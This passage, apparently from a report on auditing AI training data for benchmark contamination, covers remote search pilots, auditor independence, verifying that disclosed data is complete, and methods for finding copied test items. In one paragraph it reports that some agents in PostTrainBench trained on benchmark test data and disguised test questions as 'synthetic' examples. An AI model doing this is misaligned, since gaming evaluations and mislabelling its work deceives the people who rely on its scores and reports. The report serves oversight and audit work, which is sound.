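EleutherAI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing private data, tried the other approach. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how an evaluator searched a private dataset without ever reading it, using OpenMined's open-source software PySyft. The procedure had five steps:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but none of its private contents.
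2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI, playing the part of the developer, reviewed the program. It could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data, which stayed with EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, but not the documents.

The evaluator was looking for information about biological agents, not test questions. The dataset had over 200,000 documents, drawn from web text, instruction data and a non-public UK AI Safety Institute dataset that contained a lot of sensitive biology. The researchers used the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents.

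The program used a standard keyword method that ranks documents by how often a term appears in them, giving more weight to terms that are rare in the collection. It flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI knew which documents were about the agents, so the researchers could measure precision (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the program flagged).

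| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search for "subtilis" probably did best because people write the name in fewer ways. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and reagents. The researchers deliberately chose a simple method because they wanted to test the procedure rather than the search, so the results don't show how well a serious search would do.

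They do show why a bare count from a remote search can mislead. If a search with a recall of 0.57 found 40 leaked MATH problems, the real number would be about 70, and the developer's claim of at most 50 would be false. Nobody can calculate recall this way on a real corpus, because nobody knows in advance which documents the search should find. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before they send it in.

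The pilot mainly set out to show that the procedure could work, and it did. But it was a friendly collaboration on a dataset far smaller than a leading developer's corpus. It also left open how an evaluator could verify that its program had run as written and on the promised data. OpenMined lists this as future work, and it may be the hardest part when a developer has a headline score at stake.

### What the developer's review does to independence

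A developer has good reason to review the auditor's program, because a malicious program could copy whole documents into its output, and to review the results if they might contain private text. But a developer that does both sees every query before it runs and every result before anyone else does.

Suppose the auditor's search program would find 60 leaked MATH problems. The developer could reject the program as too broad, or ask for a stricter definition of a match that would lower the count to 45. It could also run the program, see the result, and then object to releasing the summary on confidentiality grounds. Even an honest developer would probably look harder for faults in a search that made it look bad.

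It would be better for the developer to complete all of its review before the run. The two sides could agree in advance on what the program may return, such as the number of leaked problems in each stage of training. Once the developer had approved the program, both sides would receive the result at the same time. Reporting that 60 of 5,000 problems leaked reveals almost nothing else about the corpus, so the developer doesn't need to see the result first.

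The auditor should also keep a record of every program it submitted, including the rejected ones and the developer's reasons for rejecting them. This would also protect the developer, because an auditor with unlimited queries could gradually work out which publishers' text or rivals' outputs were in the corpus, and a complete record would make that easy to spot.

Somebody still has to read doubtful cases, such as the 20 possible rewordings, and a remote search that returns only a summary doesn't allow this. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release a small sample of documents for the auditor to examine. That would help if the auditor chose the sample, but a developer choosing it could leave out the worst cases.

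The two designs therefore work better together than separately. Remote programs could do most of the searching, and a second team could easily repeat the search by submitting the same programs. One or two auditors could then visit a secure room to read the doubtful cases, which might take a day or two instead of weeks. The developer would have fewer visitors to supervise, and the auditors would not have to accept a description of text they had never seen.

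### Keeping secrets in both directions

When a benchmark is private, the auditor has test questions to keep secret, just as the developer has training data. With a public benchmark such as MATH, it doesn't matter if the developer sees the auditor's search terms. But if the auditor searches for a private test set in the ordinary way, it has to give the developer the questions. The developer could then contaminate the benchmark by training its next model on them.

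Neither design currently keeps unpublished test questions hidden from the AI developer. In the pilot, EleutherAI reviewed the program, so it would have seen any questions written into it. In the New York Times case, OpenAI loaded tens of gigabytes of the newspapers' own data onto the search machine. That was fine for published articles, but it would give OpenAI access to unpublished test questions.

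One answer is a cryptographic overlap check, in which the auditor and the developer learn how many items their two collections share without showing each other the rest. A simpler one is to search for only part of the private test and then retire those questions. If the developer trained on the whole test, searching for a random tenth of the questions should usually reveal it, though it could easily miss a small leak. The auditor could also mix the real questions with many similar decoys, but this offers weaker protection because a developer could train on all of them.

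Double-blind evaluation addresses the related problem of running a private model on a private test, but it would not search the training data.

### Searches, records and sensitive data

The agreement should first define what the auditor may search for. For the MATH claim, this would be everything that meets the claim's definition of a match, in the data from every stage of training. The agreement should also allow follow-up searches, so that an auditor who finds ten leaked problems in one vendor's files can search that vendor's other files without negotiating a new contract. The developer should be able to reject one of the auditor's search programs only if it would copy out data or overload the system, and should have to object within perhaps two working days.

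The newspapers could leave the room with notes on hits and match scores, and an auditor could do most of its work with the same kind of notes. The auditor should also keep its programs and the location and digital fingerprint of every match, so that a second team can check the result later. The matching text can stay with the developer, provided the developer preserves an unchanged copy of the corpus for a set period, such as a year after publication. Otherwise the developer could delete a disputed document, and the auditor would have no text to support its finding.

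The terms of access should specify how personal data will be removed, because heavy redaction can make the text useless to auditors. In the New York Times case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. According to the newspapers' motion, OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and the judge called the result "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". These conversations were not training data, but a contamination audit could fail in the same way. Maths problems are full of names and numbers, so a tool that blacks these out would ruin a search for them. The search program should run on the original text, and the developer should remove personal details only from the few passages that a person will read.

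Hazardous material is easier to deal with, because an auditor looking for maths problems has no reason to collect it. The agreement could bar the auditor from copying text on subjects such as dangerous pathogens and specify whom to inform if any turns up. For a benchmark about dangerous biology, however, the matches themselves would be hazardous. The pilot's approach of releasing only a summary would suit that case well, and someone cleared to handle such material could read the doubtful matches on site.

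### Who controls the report

An auditor that can search all the training data may still be barred from publishing its report. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show how this could happen. Outside assessors had to submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval. "Confidential Information" included the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, which stayed protected as long as they remained secret.

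OpenAI wrote that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it let METR, Apollo and others publish. But if it applied the same terms to an audit of training data, it could veto a finding that 60 MATH problems had leaked, and the auditor couldn't disclose the clause that allowed the veto. Waiting two years might not help, since OpenAI would presumably consider its corpus a trade secret.

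OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are considerably better, since they restrict what it can redact and let assessors say when redactions matter, but they apparently took some argument to reach. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Only weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

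The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

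The companies disputed parts of this (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with reviewers, and that those it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. But it reserves the right to check and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any substantial redactions.

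Both of Reuters' sources on the talks said the two companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5. One source added that Anthropic seemed to have made progress with some reviewers by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let review firms publish confidential details without consent. If that is accurate, some developers have already accepted more than a contamination auditor would need.

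Anthropic's exception for new firms would currently cover every auditor, because nobody has yet audited a leading developer's training data for contamination. It would give Anthropic a veto over the reports that readers have least reason to take on trust. A new firm is more likely to misunderstand something, but a right to point out errors would address that worry without giving Anthropic a veto.

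The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would also restrict the very few organizations that could do this work. Readers mostly want to compare scores from different developers, which is easier if one auditor has applied the same definition of a match to each. A rule against moving notes or staff directly from one developer's secure room to another's might protect secrets nearly as well. If employees observe the auditor, the court protocol sets a sensible limit by letting them watch only from outside the room and only to prevent copying.

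The agreement should specify what the developer can and can't cut from the report. The developer could remove quotations from the corpus, vendor names, dataset sizes and technical details of the filter, but should never be able to remove the number of leaked problems found, the stages searched, the definition of a match or the auditor's estimate of how much the search missed. If the developer considers any of those last four facts too secret to publish, it should say so before the audit begins, and probably shouldn't make the claim being audited.

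The auditor also needs an explicit right, like the one Transluce has at OpenAI, to state what the developer refused. That right has to override the general confidentiality clause, because a contract like the one OpenAI published in 2025 would otherwise make the refusal confidential.

Finally, the agreement needs a deadline for the developer's review of the report. The court protocol gave OpenAI seven business days to respond to a request for extracts and three more to discuss any objection. A developer could have perhaps 15 business days to correct errors in the report and propose cuts, and the named referee would rule on disagreements within another five. After that, the auditor would publish, even if a new model was due out the same week. If the developer ended the audit early, the auditor should still be free to publish what it had searched, what it had found and the date its access stopped.

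## Confirming that the data shown is the data the model was trained on

An auditor could search every file a developer provided, find no problems from the MATH benchmark, and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on any, because one fine-tuning dataset was on a server that nobody mentioned. The omission might be accidental, since several teams may have handled the data and the people preparing for the audit may not know about a vendor's files that another team used once. But a developer that wanted to hide contamination would leave out the contaminated dataset. The pilot by EleutherAI and OpenMined did not solve this problem.

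### Existence and completeness

The distinction financial auditors draw between existence and completeness is useful here. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, treats the two as separate claims that a company makes in its accounts. Existence means that the assets and transactions in the accounts are real, and completeness means that the accounts include everything they should.

For training data, existence means that the model trained on every file on the developer's list, and completeness means that the list includes every file the model trained on. An auditor can check existence by looking for each listed file in the training records. This doesn't work for completeness, because the auditor wouldn't look for a file that was left off the list.

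PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, makes the same point about accounts. An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can check that each shipment in the company's shipping documents appears in the accounts as a sale.

The log of the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, is probably the closest equivalent in AI training to shipping documents in a financial audit. The auditor should start from the log and trace its entries back to the files the developer provided. Starting from the files would only confirm that the developer used the files it provided.

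### What each kind of record can show

| Evidence | What it can catch | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests (lists of the files in each dataset) and file hashes | Files that someone changed or swapped after listing them | A file that never got onto the list has no hash to check |
| Data-loader logs | Data that reached the model but isn't in any manifest | Staff can edit logs, lose them in a crash or record only totals |
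| Token counts set against compute records | A large dataset missing from the manifests | Estimates are rough, and swapping one file for another leaves the total unchanged |
| Version histories | A dataset that someone added for one run and later removed | Developers can rewrite histories, and may keep large files elsewhere |
| Vendor invoices | Purchased data that the developer didn't provide | Many benchmarks are free to download, so there is no invoice |
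| Staff interviews | Late changes and shortcuts that nobody wrote down | People forget, leave or never knew |
| Signed statements | Little directly, though having to sign may prompt someone to check | An honest person can sign a false statement, and a dishonest one can lie |

Hashes offer only limited proof of what a model was trained on. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for using them to verify training, cautions that the method guarantees only that the model trained on the data provided. And if a developer first hashes its files a week before an audit, the hashes show only that the files didn't change during that week. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which engineers submit training jobs to a platform that itself hashes the dataset and signs the record. But it is a proof of concept for tables and images,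 and the platform would have no record of a job run elsewhere.

Logs are more useful because they record the data the model was trained on. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model ran for 23,852 updates, each on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That comes to 50.0 billion tokens, which matches the stage's stated size. An auditor could do the same calculation for a commercial model.

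Counting tokens doesn't reveal every change to the training data. The researchers reran that stage after replacing 24,081 of the sequences, mostly with documents they had chosen, and both runs processed the same number of tokens.

Compute records give the auditor a separate estimate of the total number of training tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). By that rule, it was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

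However, developers often calculate the number of operations from the token count, in which case agreement between the two proves nothing. The auditor should work from chip-hours or electricity use instead. These give only a rough figure, because the share of time that chips spend on useful work varies. For a model like Llama 3.1, an error of 5% would be nearly 0.8 trillion tokens.

Where possible, the auditor should get records directly from vendors and cloud providers. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable outside source more reliable than evidence from inside the company. If the company passes on outside records as electronic files, its auditor has to check whether the company changed them, or test the controls meant to prevent changes.

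The same standard warns that questioning staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion. That warning matters more as developers hand training work to AI agents. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tested whether agents could carry out post-training on their own, found that some loaded a benchmark's test data from Hugging Face and trained on it. Others wrote test questions into their data-preparation scripts and disguised them as "synthetic" examples. Staff who saw only that label wouldn't know about the test questions, so the auditor should read the scripts and open some of the files.

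### A worked example: 0.8 trillion missing tokens

In an invented example, logs show that Model X was trained on 15.0 trillion tokens in a single pass through its pretraining data, but the manifests account for only 14.2 trillion. The other 0.8 trillion tokens are 5.3% of the training total.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. The team may have written the manifests before adding some late data, counted tokens with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), or restarted the run after a crash and logged some text twice. But a gap this large could also contain an entire undisclosed dataset. The auditor should ask the developer to account for the gap source by source, then search any data that turns up. If the developer can explain only 0.6 trillion tokens, the auditor still doesn't know what was in the other 0.2 trillion.

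A benchmark file with 500 questions of 200 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, or about one part in 150 million of the corpus. Even if the totals in the logs and manifests agreed to within 0.01%, the difference could be as large as 1.5 billion tokens, enough for 15,000 copies of the file. Comparing totals can therefore expose a missing dataset but not a missing benchmark file.

The auditor can do somewhat better by comparing each training stage separately. If Model X's reinforcement learning used 50,000 tasks, 500 leaked questions would be 1% of them. With so few tasks, the auditor could also require the log and the task list to match item by item.

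Matching individual items would also work for pretraining if the developer had logged a hash of each sequence during training. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, 15.0 trillion tokens make about 3.7 billion sequences. A 32-byte hash of each would take up less than 120 gigabytes, a small fraction of the corpus's size. The auditor could rebuild the sequences from the files provided, using the developer's code, and list every logged hash that had no match. If the developer had withheld the benchmark file, the list would include the 25 or so sequences needed to hold it.

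The developer would have to record those hashes during training, because a list made afterwards shows only the data the model was supposed to be trained on. This method would be good at catching a file that an honest developer had lost track of, but a dishonest developer could still edit the log.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can test whether a log is genuine by repeating some of the training it describes. Repeating all of it would be far too expensive and still wouldn't show whether the log is genuine. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting points end up with different weights, and both results are valid. But if the auditor starts from a saved checkpoint and uses the same data in the same order, a short stretch of training should produce nearly the same weights as it did originally.

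Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested whether they could confirm what data a small GPT-2 model was trained on. They split its training into 18 segments and added undeclared data to one of them. When they retrained that segment on only the declared data, the resulting weights differed measurably from the original ones, even when the undeclared data was GitHub code that made up only 5% of the segment.

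In that experiment, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 250 times the size of the invented benchmark file. The researchers acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. If someone had trained the model on a benchmark file in only one segment, an auditor who retrained a random 1% of segments would have a 99% chance of not retraining that one. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because part of the method requires the data to be fixed before training starts.

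### Testing the model for text that isn't in the data

The model's outputs may reveal that the auditor wasn't given every training file. If the model can complete a MATH test problem that appears nowhere in the data provided, it may have learned the problem from a missing file.

Choi and colleagues found that memorization tests couldn't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test for. This is less of a problem for a contamination auditor, who is looking for a particular benchmark and has a copy of it. The tests are still unreliable, because they can miss a benchmark the model was trained on or flag one it wasn't trained on.

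Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found short passages that the models could complete verbatim. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of those passages. In many cases near-copies or shorter fragments had remained in the data, and some passages were predictable, such as numbers counting upward. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

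If a model completes a benchmark problem that the auditor did not find in the corpus, the auditor should search again for near-copies before accusing the developer of withholding data. If the model can complete 30 MATH problems and the corpus contains near-copies of only five, the auditor has good reason to ask where the other 25 came from.

A model's failure to complete a problem is very weak evidence that no file is missing. The OLMo 2 researchers had an ideal comparison model, trained on identical data apart from the documents they swapped in. Their test, set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. They had to insert research papers between four and eight times before the test caught most of them.

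Testing a whole benchmark at once works better. The researchers could detect the training 80% of the time by pooling results from 13 matched pairs of documents, one seen and one unseen in each pair. They needed 87 pairs when they compared against a checkpoint from before the training stage, which an auditor could request from a developer. A benchmark of 500 questions has more than enough items for this.

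But many of the documents in the experiment were far longer than a benchmark question, so each one probably gave more evidence than a question would. The auditor would also need unseen questions that closely resemble the benchmark's, since a poor match probably caused LLM Dataset Inference's false alarms about OLMo 2.

### Base models and synthetic data

Even if a developer provides all of its own data, other data may have influenced the model indirectly. The developer may have started from another company's base model or trained on text that another company's model generated. In either case, the auditor usually can't see the other model's training data.

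If Model X started from weights that another company had published, it may have memorised MATH problems before its developer trained it. A search of the developer's files would not reveal this. The auditor could test the base model on MATH and on newly written problems, but that would again mean inferring contamination from the model's behavior. It would be better for the other company to commission its own audit, so that the two audits together covered all of the training. If the base model is one of the developer's own earlier models, the auditor should ask for that model's training data too.

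The risk from synthetic data is harder to see, because a model can pass on what it learned from a test without reproducing any of the questions. *Data Laundering* (2024) trained a "teacher" model on test data, then trained a "student" model to imitate the teacher on a legitimate dataset. One very small student model scored 62.31% on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test on which similar models otherwise do no better than guessing.

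*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that test knowledge can pass to a student model even through meaningless sequences of numbers. A decontamination filter would find nothing to remove, because the student's data contains no test questions. The claim that Model X has at most 50 leaked problems could then be true even though its score was inflated.

It is unclear how much this matters for leading models. *Data Laundering* used tiny student models and a deliberately contaminated teacher. A student can also learn more when it sees the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, and a developer that uses another company's model often gets only the text. But a developer that wanted to cheat could contaminate its own teacher and never release it. If any of the developer's own models generated synthetic data, the auditor should therefore search those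 models' training data too.

### What cryptographic records could add

Only a cryptographic record made during training could show, without relying on the developer's honesty, that a model's weights came from the declared data and nothing else. No system for making such a record works at frontier scale in 2026.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every training step and reruns a random sample of steps as a check. The record can later show that the model did not train on a particular text. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training of the largest by up to 19%. In June, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept for frontier pretraining was about three years away. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. Until such a system works, auditors will have trouble ruling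 out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to rule it out only at AAL-4, their highest assurance level.

An outsider could also keep its own records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the traffic. The auditor could then check the developer's list against a record that the developer couldn't edit. But this would not reveal training in an undeclared data centre.

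## Searching the corpus for test material

Once the auditor is reasonably confident that it has all of Model X's training data, it can look for the 5,000 MATH test problems. Exact copies are quick to find. Reworded or translated copies need methods that take more compute and also return many texts that only look similar. The auditor should therefore start with the searches that take the least compute and have people review only the doubtful cases that remain.

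### The procedure

In one MATH problem, the sum of two numbers is 25, their difference is 11, and the task is to find the larger number. The problem is only 20 words long, but copies of it could take many forms.

The auditor first normalizes the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, extra spaces and different ways of typing the same formula. A copy in capitals then matches the original, but a copy with "twenty-five" instead of 25 doesn't unless the auditor adds a rule for it. The auditor can also normalize too much. If the program deleted all digits, every exercise about the sum and difference of two numbers would become the same problem.

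The next step is to search for each problem word for word. This finds a copy even on a worksheet with 50 other problems, but misses one in which someone changed a single word. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for AI2's Olmo 3. AI2 had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The copies probably explain much of the rise, and AI2 has since fixed the error.

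The auditor should search for solutions as well as questions, because either can leak without the other. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as separate texts in their proposed protocol for reporting overlap on private data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one large web corpus, about 83% of copied questions came with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, while about 11% had no answer.

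To catch partial copies, the auditor looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. With n = 13, the search would catch a copy that ends "what is the larger number?", because its first 16 words match the original. It would miss a copy with a different sum and difference, because the longest run it shares with the original is eight words.

A shorter n would catch that copy too, but it would also flag a lot of text that wasn't copied. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with problems drawn from wireless-engineering papers. Some of the papers were newer than the training text being searched, so any matches with them were probably coincidences. With n at 8, 64.5% of the problems from newer papers matched something. The share fell to 23.6% at 10, 3.1% at 13 and 1.3% at 15. Engineering papers share many stock phrases, so other kinds of text may produce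 fewer coincidences. Very short runs flag far too much text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, first compared runs of four characters, but had to drop the rule because it removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples.

The auditor also has to decide how much of a question must match. Xu and colleagues split each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and call it "dirty" if at least 80% of those stretches appear in the corpus. This avoids flagging a question over one common phrase, but a very short question can still match by accident. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a common-sense test, turned up in an unrelated dialogue.

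Some benchmark authors mark their files with a long random string called a canary. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists such markers among the ways to protect test data. Searching for the string finds any copy of the file that still contains it, but misses a problem that someone pasted into a forum without it. Auditors also need to check each hit, since a page that discusses the marker may not contain any test questions.

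Near-duplicate search measures the overall similarity of two texts. A standard method, MinHash, breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words and estimates what share of all the runs appears in both. With three-word runs and a cut-off of 80%, it would catch a 100-word problem with one name changed, because the two versions still share about 94% of their runs. But it would miss the two-number problem if someone changed only the 25 to 26, because that text is so short that one change lowers the share to 71%.

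*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a better tool for short problems. The program searches for the same sequence of words but can replace a word with a similar one, add a word or drop one, with each change lowering the match score. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it found a version of the two-number problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. The two versions share at most six consecutive words, so even an eight-word rule would have missed the match. The program is less good at matching phrases of different lengths, such as "U.S." and "United States".

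To find a Spanish translation of the problem, which all of these methods would miss, the auditor needs to search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor then examines the training texts closest to each test problem. A good multilingual model should place the Spanish version near the English one, but the auditor will still miss any copy that ranks below the texts they check. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked only at the closest training text, they found an equivalent for 28% of their problems from the programming site Codeforces. Checking the closest 100 in each dataset raised this to 76%.

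The last step is to judge the candidates, and a language model can do most of this. The one that Spiesberger and colleagues used recognized at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled as the same problem, but it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of a more general training problem. People should read the cases that could change the conclusion, though they won't always agree. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), two researchers separately made 117 judgments about possible leaks and initially agreed on 77% of them.

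### What developers' published rules would catch

Spiesberger and colleagues also collected developers' published decontamination rules. They tried several on pairs of equivalent problems they had found in Olmo 3's data, some from Codeforces and some from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

| Model | Published rule | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact and partial matches, 20-grams | 0.78% | 0.04% |
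| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, then further checks on the hits | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams of unstated length, and a check for meaning | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | 13-grams | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Exact matches | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Shared stretches of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
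| GPT-3 (2020) | 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |

The rules for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now mainly of historical interest, but the newer ones don't look clearly better. Almost all of them compare wording. Only Google mentions a check for meaning, without explaining how it works. Anthropic's rule removed the fewest pairs, probably because a run of 20 is harder to match than a run of 13. All the methods the researchers tried, including some that no developer in the table uses, together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

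These percentages somewhat understate how well the rules work. AI2 had already filtered the data, which probably removed many of the easy-to-find copies before the researchers started, so the same rules would presumably remove a larger share of the copies in an unfiltered corpus. But an auditor also gets the data after filtering. If it only reran Model X's own filter, it would learn whether the filter had worked as described, but very little about the copies the filter couldn't find.

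Newer releases often leave out the procedure or refer readers to an older document. Nemotron 3.5 is a welcome exception, as NVIDIA reports using a language model to sort suspicious pairs.

### Test problems in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "soft contamination" for training data that has the same content as a test item in different words. To look for it, they embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They had one language model judge the closest matches and a stronger one recheck those the first flagged. They found equivalents for 76% of Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem.

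The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. MBPP includes tasks like computing the volume of a sphere or finding the even numbers in a list, which any large collection of code will contain. The researchers also define an equivalent broadly, as a training example that teaches a model enough to solve the test problem. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the stretch of a binary string in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems have the same solution.

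That second problem is a standard exercise that many programmers learn, so it would be harsh to accuse a developer of leaking the test by including it in training data. Pairs of different problems that use the same algorithm made up 63% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs the researchers classified. Only about 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim copies, paraphrases or translations into another human or programming language. Under the Model X claim, a training item counts if it rewords or translates a test problem, or if someone generated it from one. An auditor applying that definition shouldn't count a different problem that needs the same method, but could report such cases separately.

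Soft contamination can still raise scores a lot. The researchers had a program write new stories around the clues in MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of half the mysteries. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half it had not trained on. Training on exact copies had about the same effect. Accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's style of problem more than detective work in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles, so the comparison might have missed an improvement.

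The results on other benchmarks were mixed:

- On MBPP, training on reworded versions of half the exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 points on the rest. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have become a better programmer.
- On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The results are hard to interpret, since Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

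The researchers then tried to imitate a natural amount of contamination. They replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with four new versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the three models they tried scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models fine-tuned on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model had got worse.

The word "natural" is debatable here. The rate of four in 10,000 for each problem comes from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, while Olmo 3's data had no natural equivalents of MuSR. One small benchmark is also unlikely to supply 5% of a developer's fine-tuning data by accident. Still, the experiment gives auditors reason to check for more than matching wording, and to suspect that 50 leaked problems can affect more than 50 answers.

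Translations are much easier to define and may be easier to overlook. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* checked its training data for several public tests and found a 27.1% overlap with a Russian set of malicious prompts, including 200 verbatim matches. The overlap with the English translation of the same prompts was 0.07%, so someone who checked only the English version would have found almost no contamination. An auditor could translate the MATH problems into the main languages of the corpus and repeat the text search, which would cost very little.

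Yoneda and colleagues used a narrower method and found far fewer reworded problems. They checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338, and their program flagged 36 more. They read those 36 and confirmed 29 as real matches, of which 18 had small changes of wording and 11 had different numbers. Their program relies on similar words in a similar order, so it would miss most of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues counted.

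### Why a random sample is not enough

Searching a random sample takes less work than searching the whole corpus, but it can easily miss test material that appears in only a few documents. Suppose that 100 of 10 billion documents contain MATH problems. A sample of one million would include 0.01 of them on average, so the auditor would have about a 1% chance of finding any. If the auditor samples a fraction *f* of the corpus, the probability of missing all 100 is about (1 − *f*)^100. To get that below 5%, the auditor has to sample nearly 3% of the corpus, or about 300 million documents.

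Even then, the auditor would typically find only two or three of the 100 documents. That would prove a leak but give little evidence of whether it involved 20 problems or 80, and the claim about Model X depends on that number.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared 12 benchmarks with samples of up to one million documents from each of four public corpora. For nine of the 12, fewer than 0.3% of the items shared a 13-gram with any sample. On the DCLM corpus, it flagged only two questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Xu and colleagues searched all 17 terabytes of DCLM-baseline and classed 32.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions they tried as dirty. They used a different matching rule, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. But a low count from a sample is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

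Samples are more useful for checking the search. The auditor could read a few hundred texts that scored just below the cut-off. If several turned out to be MATH problems, the auditor should lower the cut-off and search again.

### What it costs to search everything

Searching a whole corpus for exact matches is affordable. The original infini-gram program sorts every position in the text, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. Infini-gram mini allows the same kind of lookup with a compressed index. The table gives measured costs on single servers with 128 virtual processors.

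| Program | Text indexed | Time | Index size | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 6.7 TB | 61 hours | 9.9 TB, without the text | Exact |
| infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 50 days | 20 TB | Exact |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 6.7 TB | 54 hours | 21.6 TB, with the text | Exact and similar wording |

The figures for infini-gram and SoftMatcha 2 come from Yoneda and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report a much larger infini-gram index, about six times the size of the text, so its storage needs are less certain than they appear in the table.

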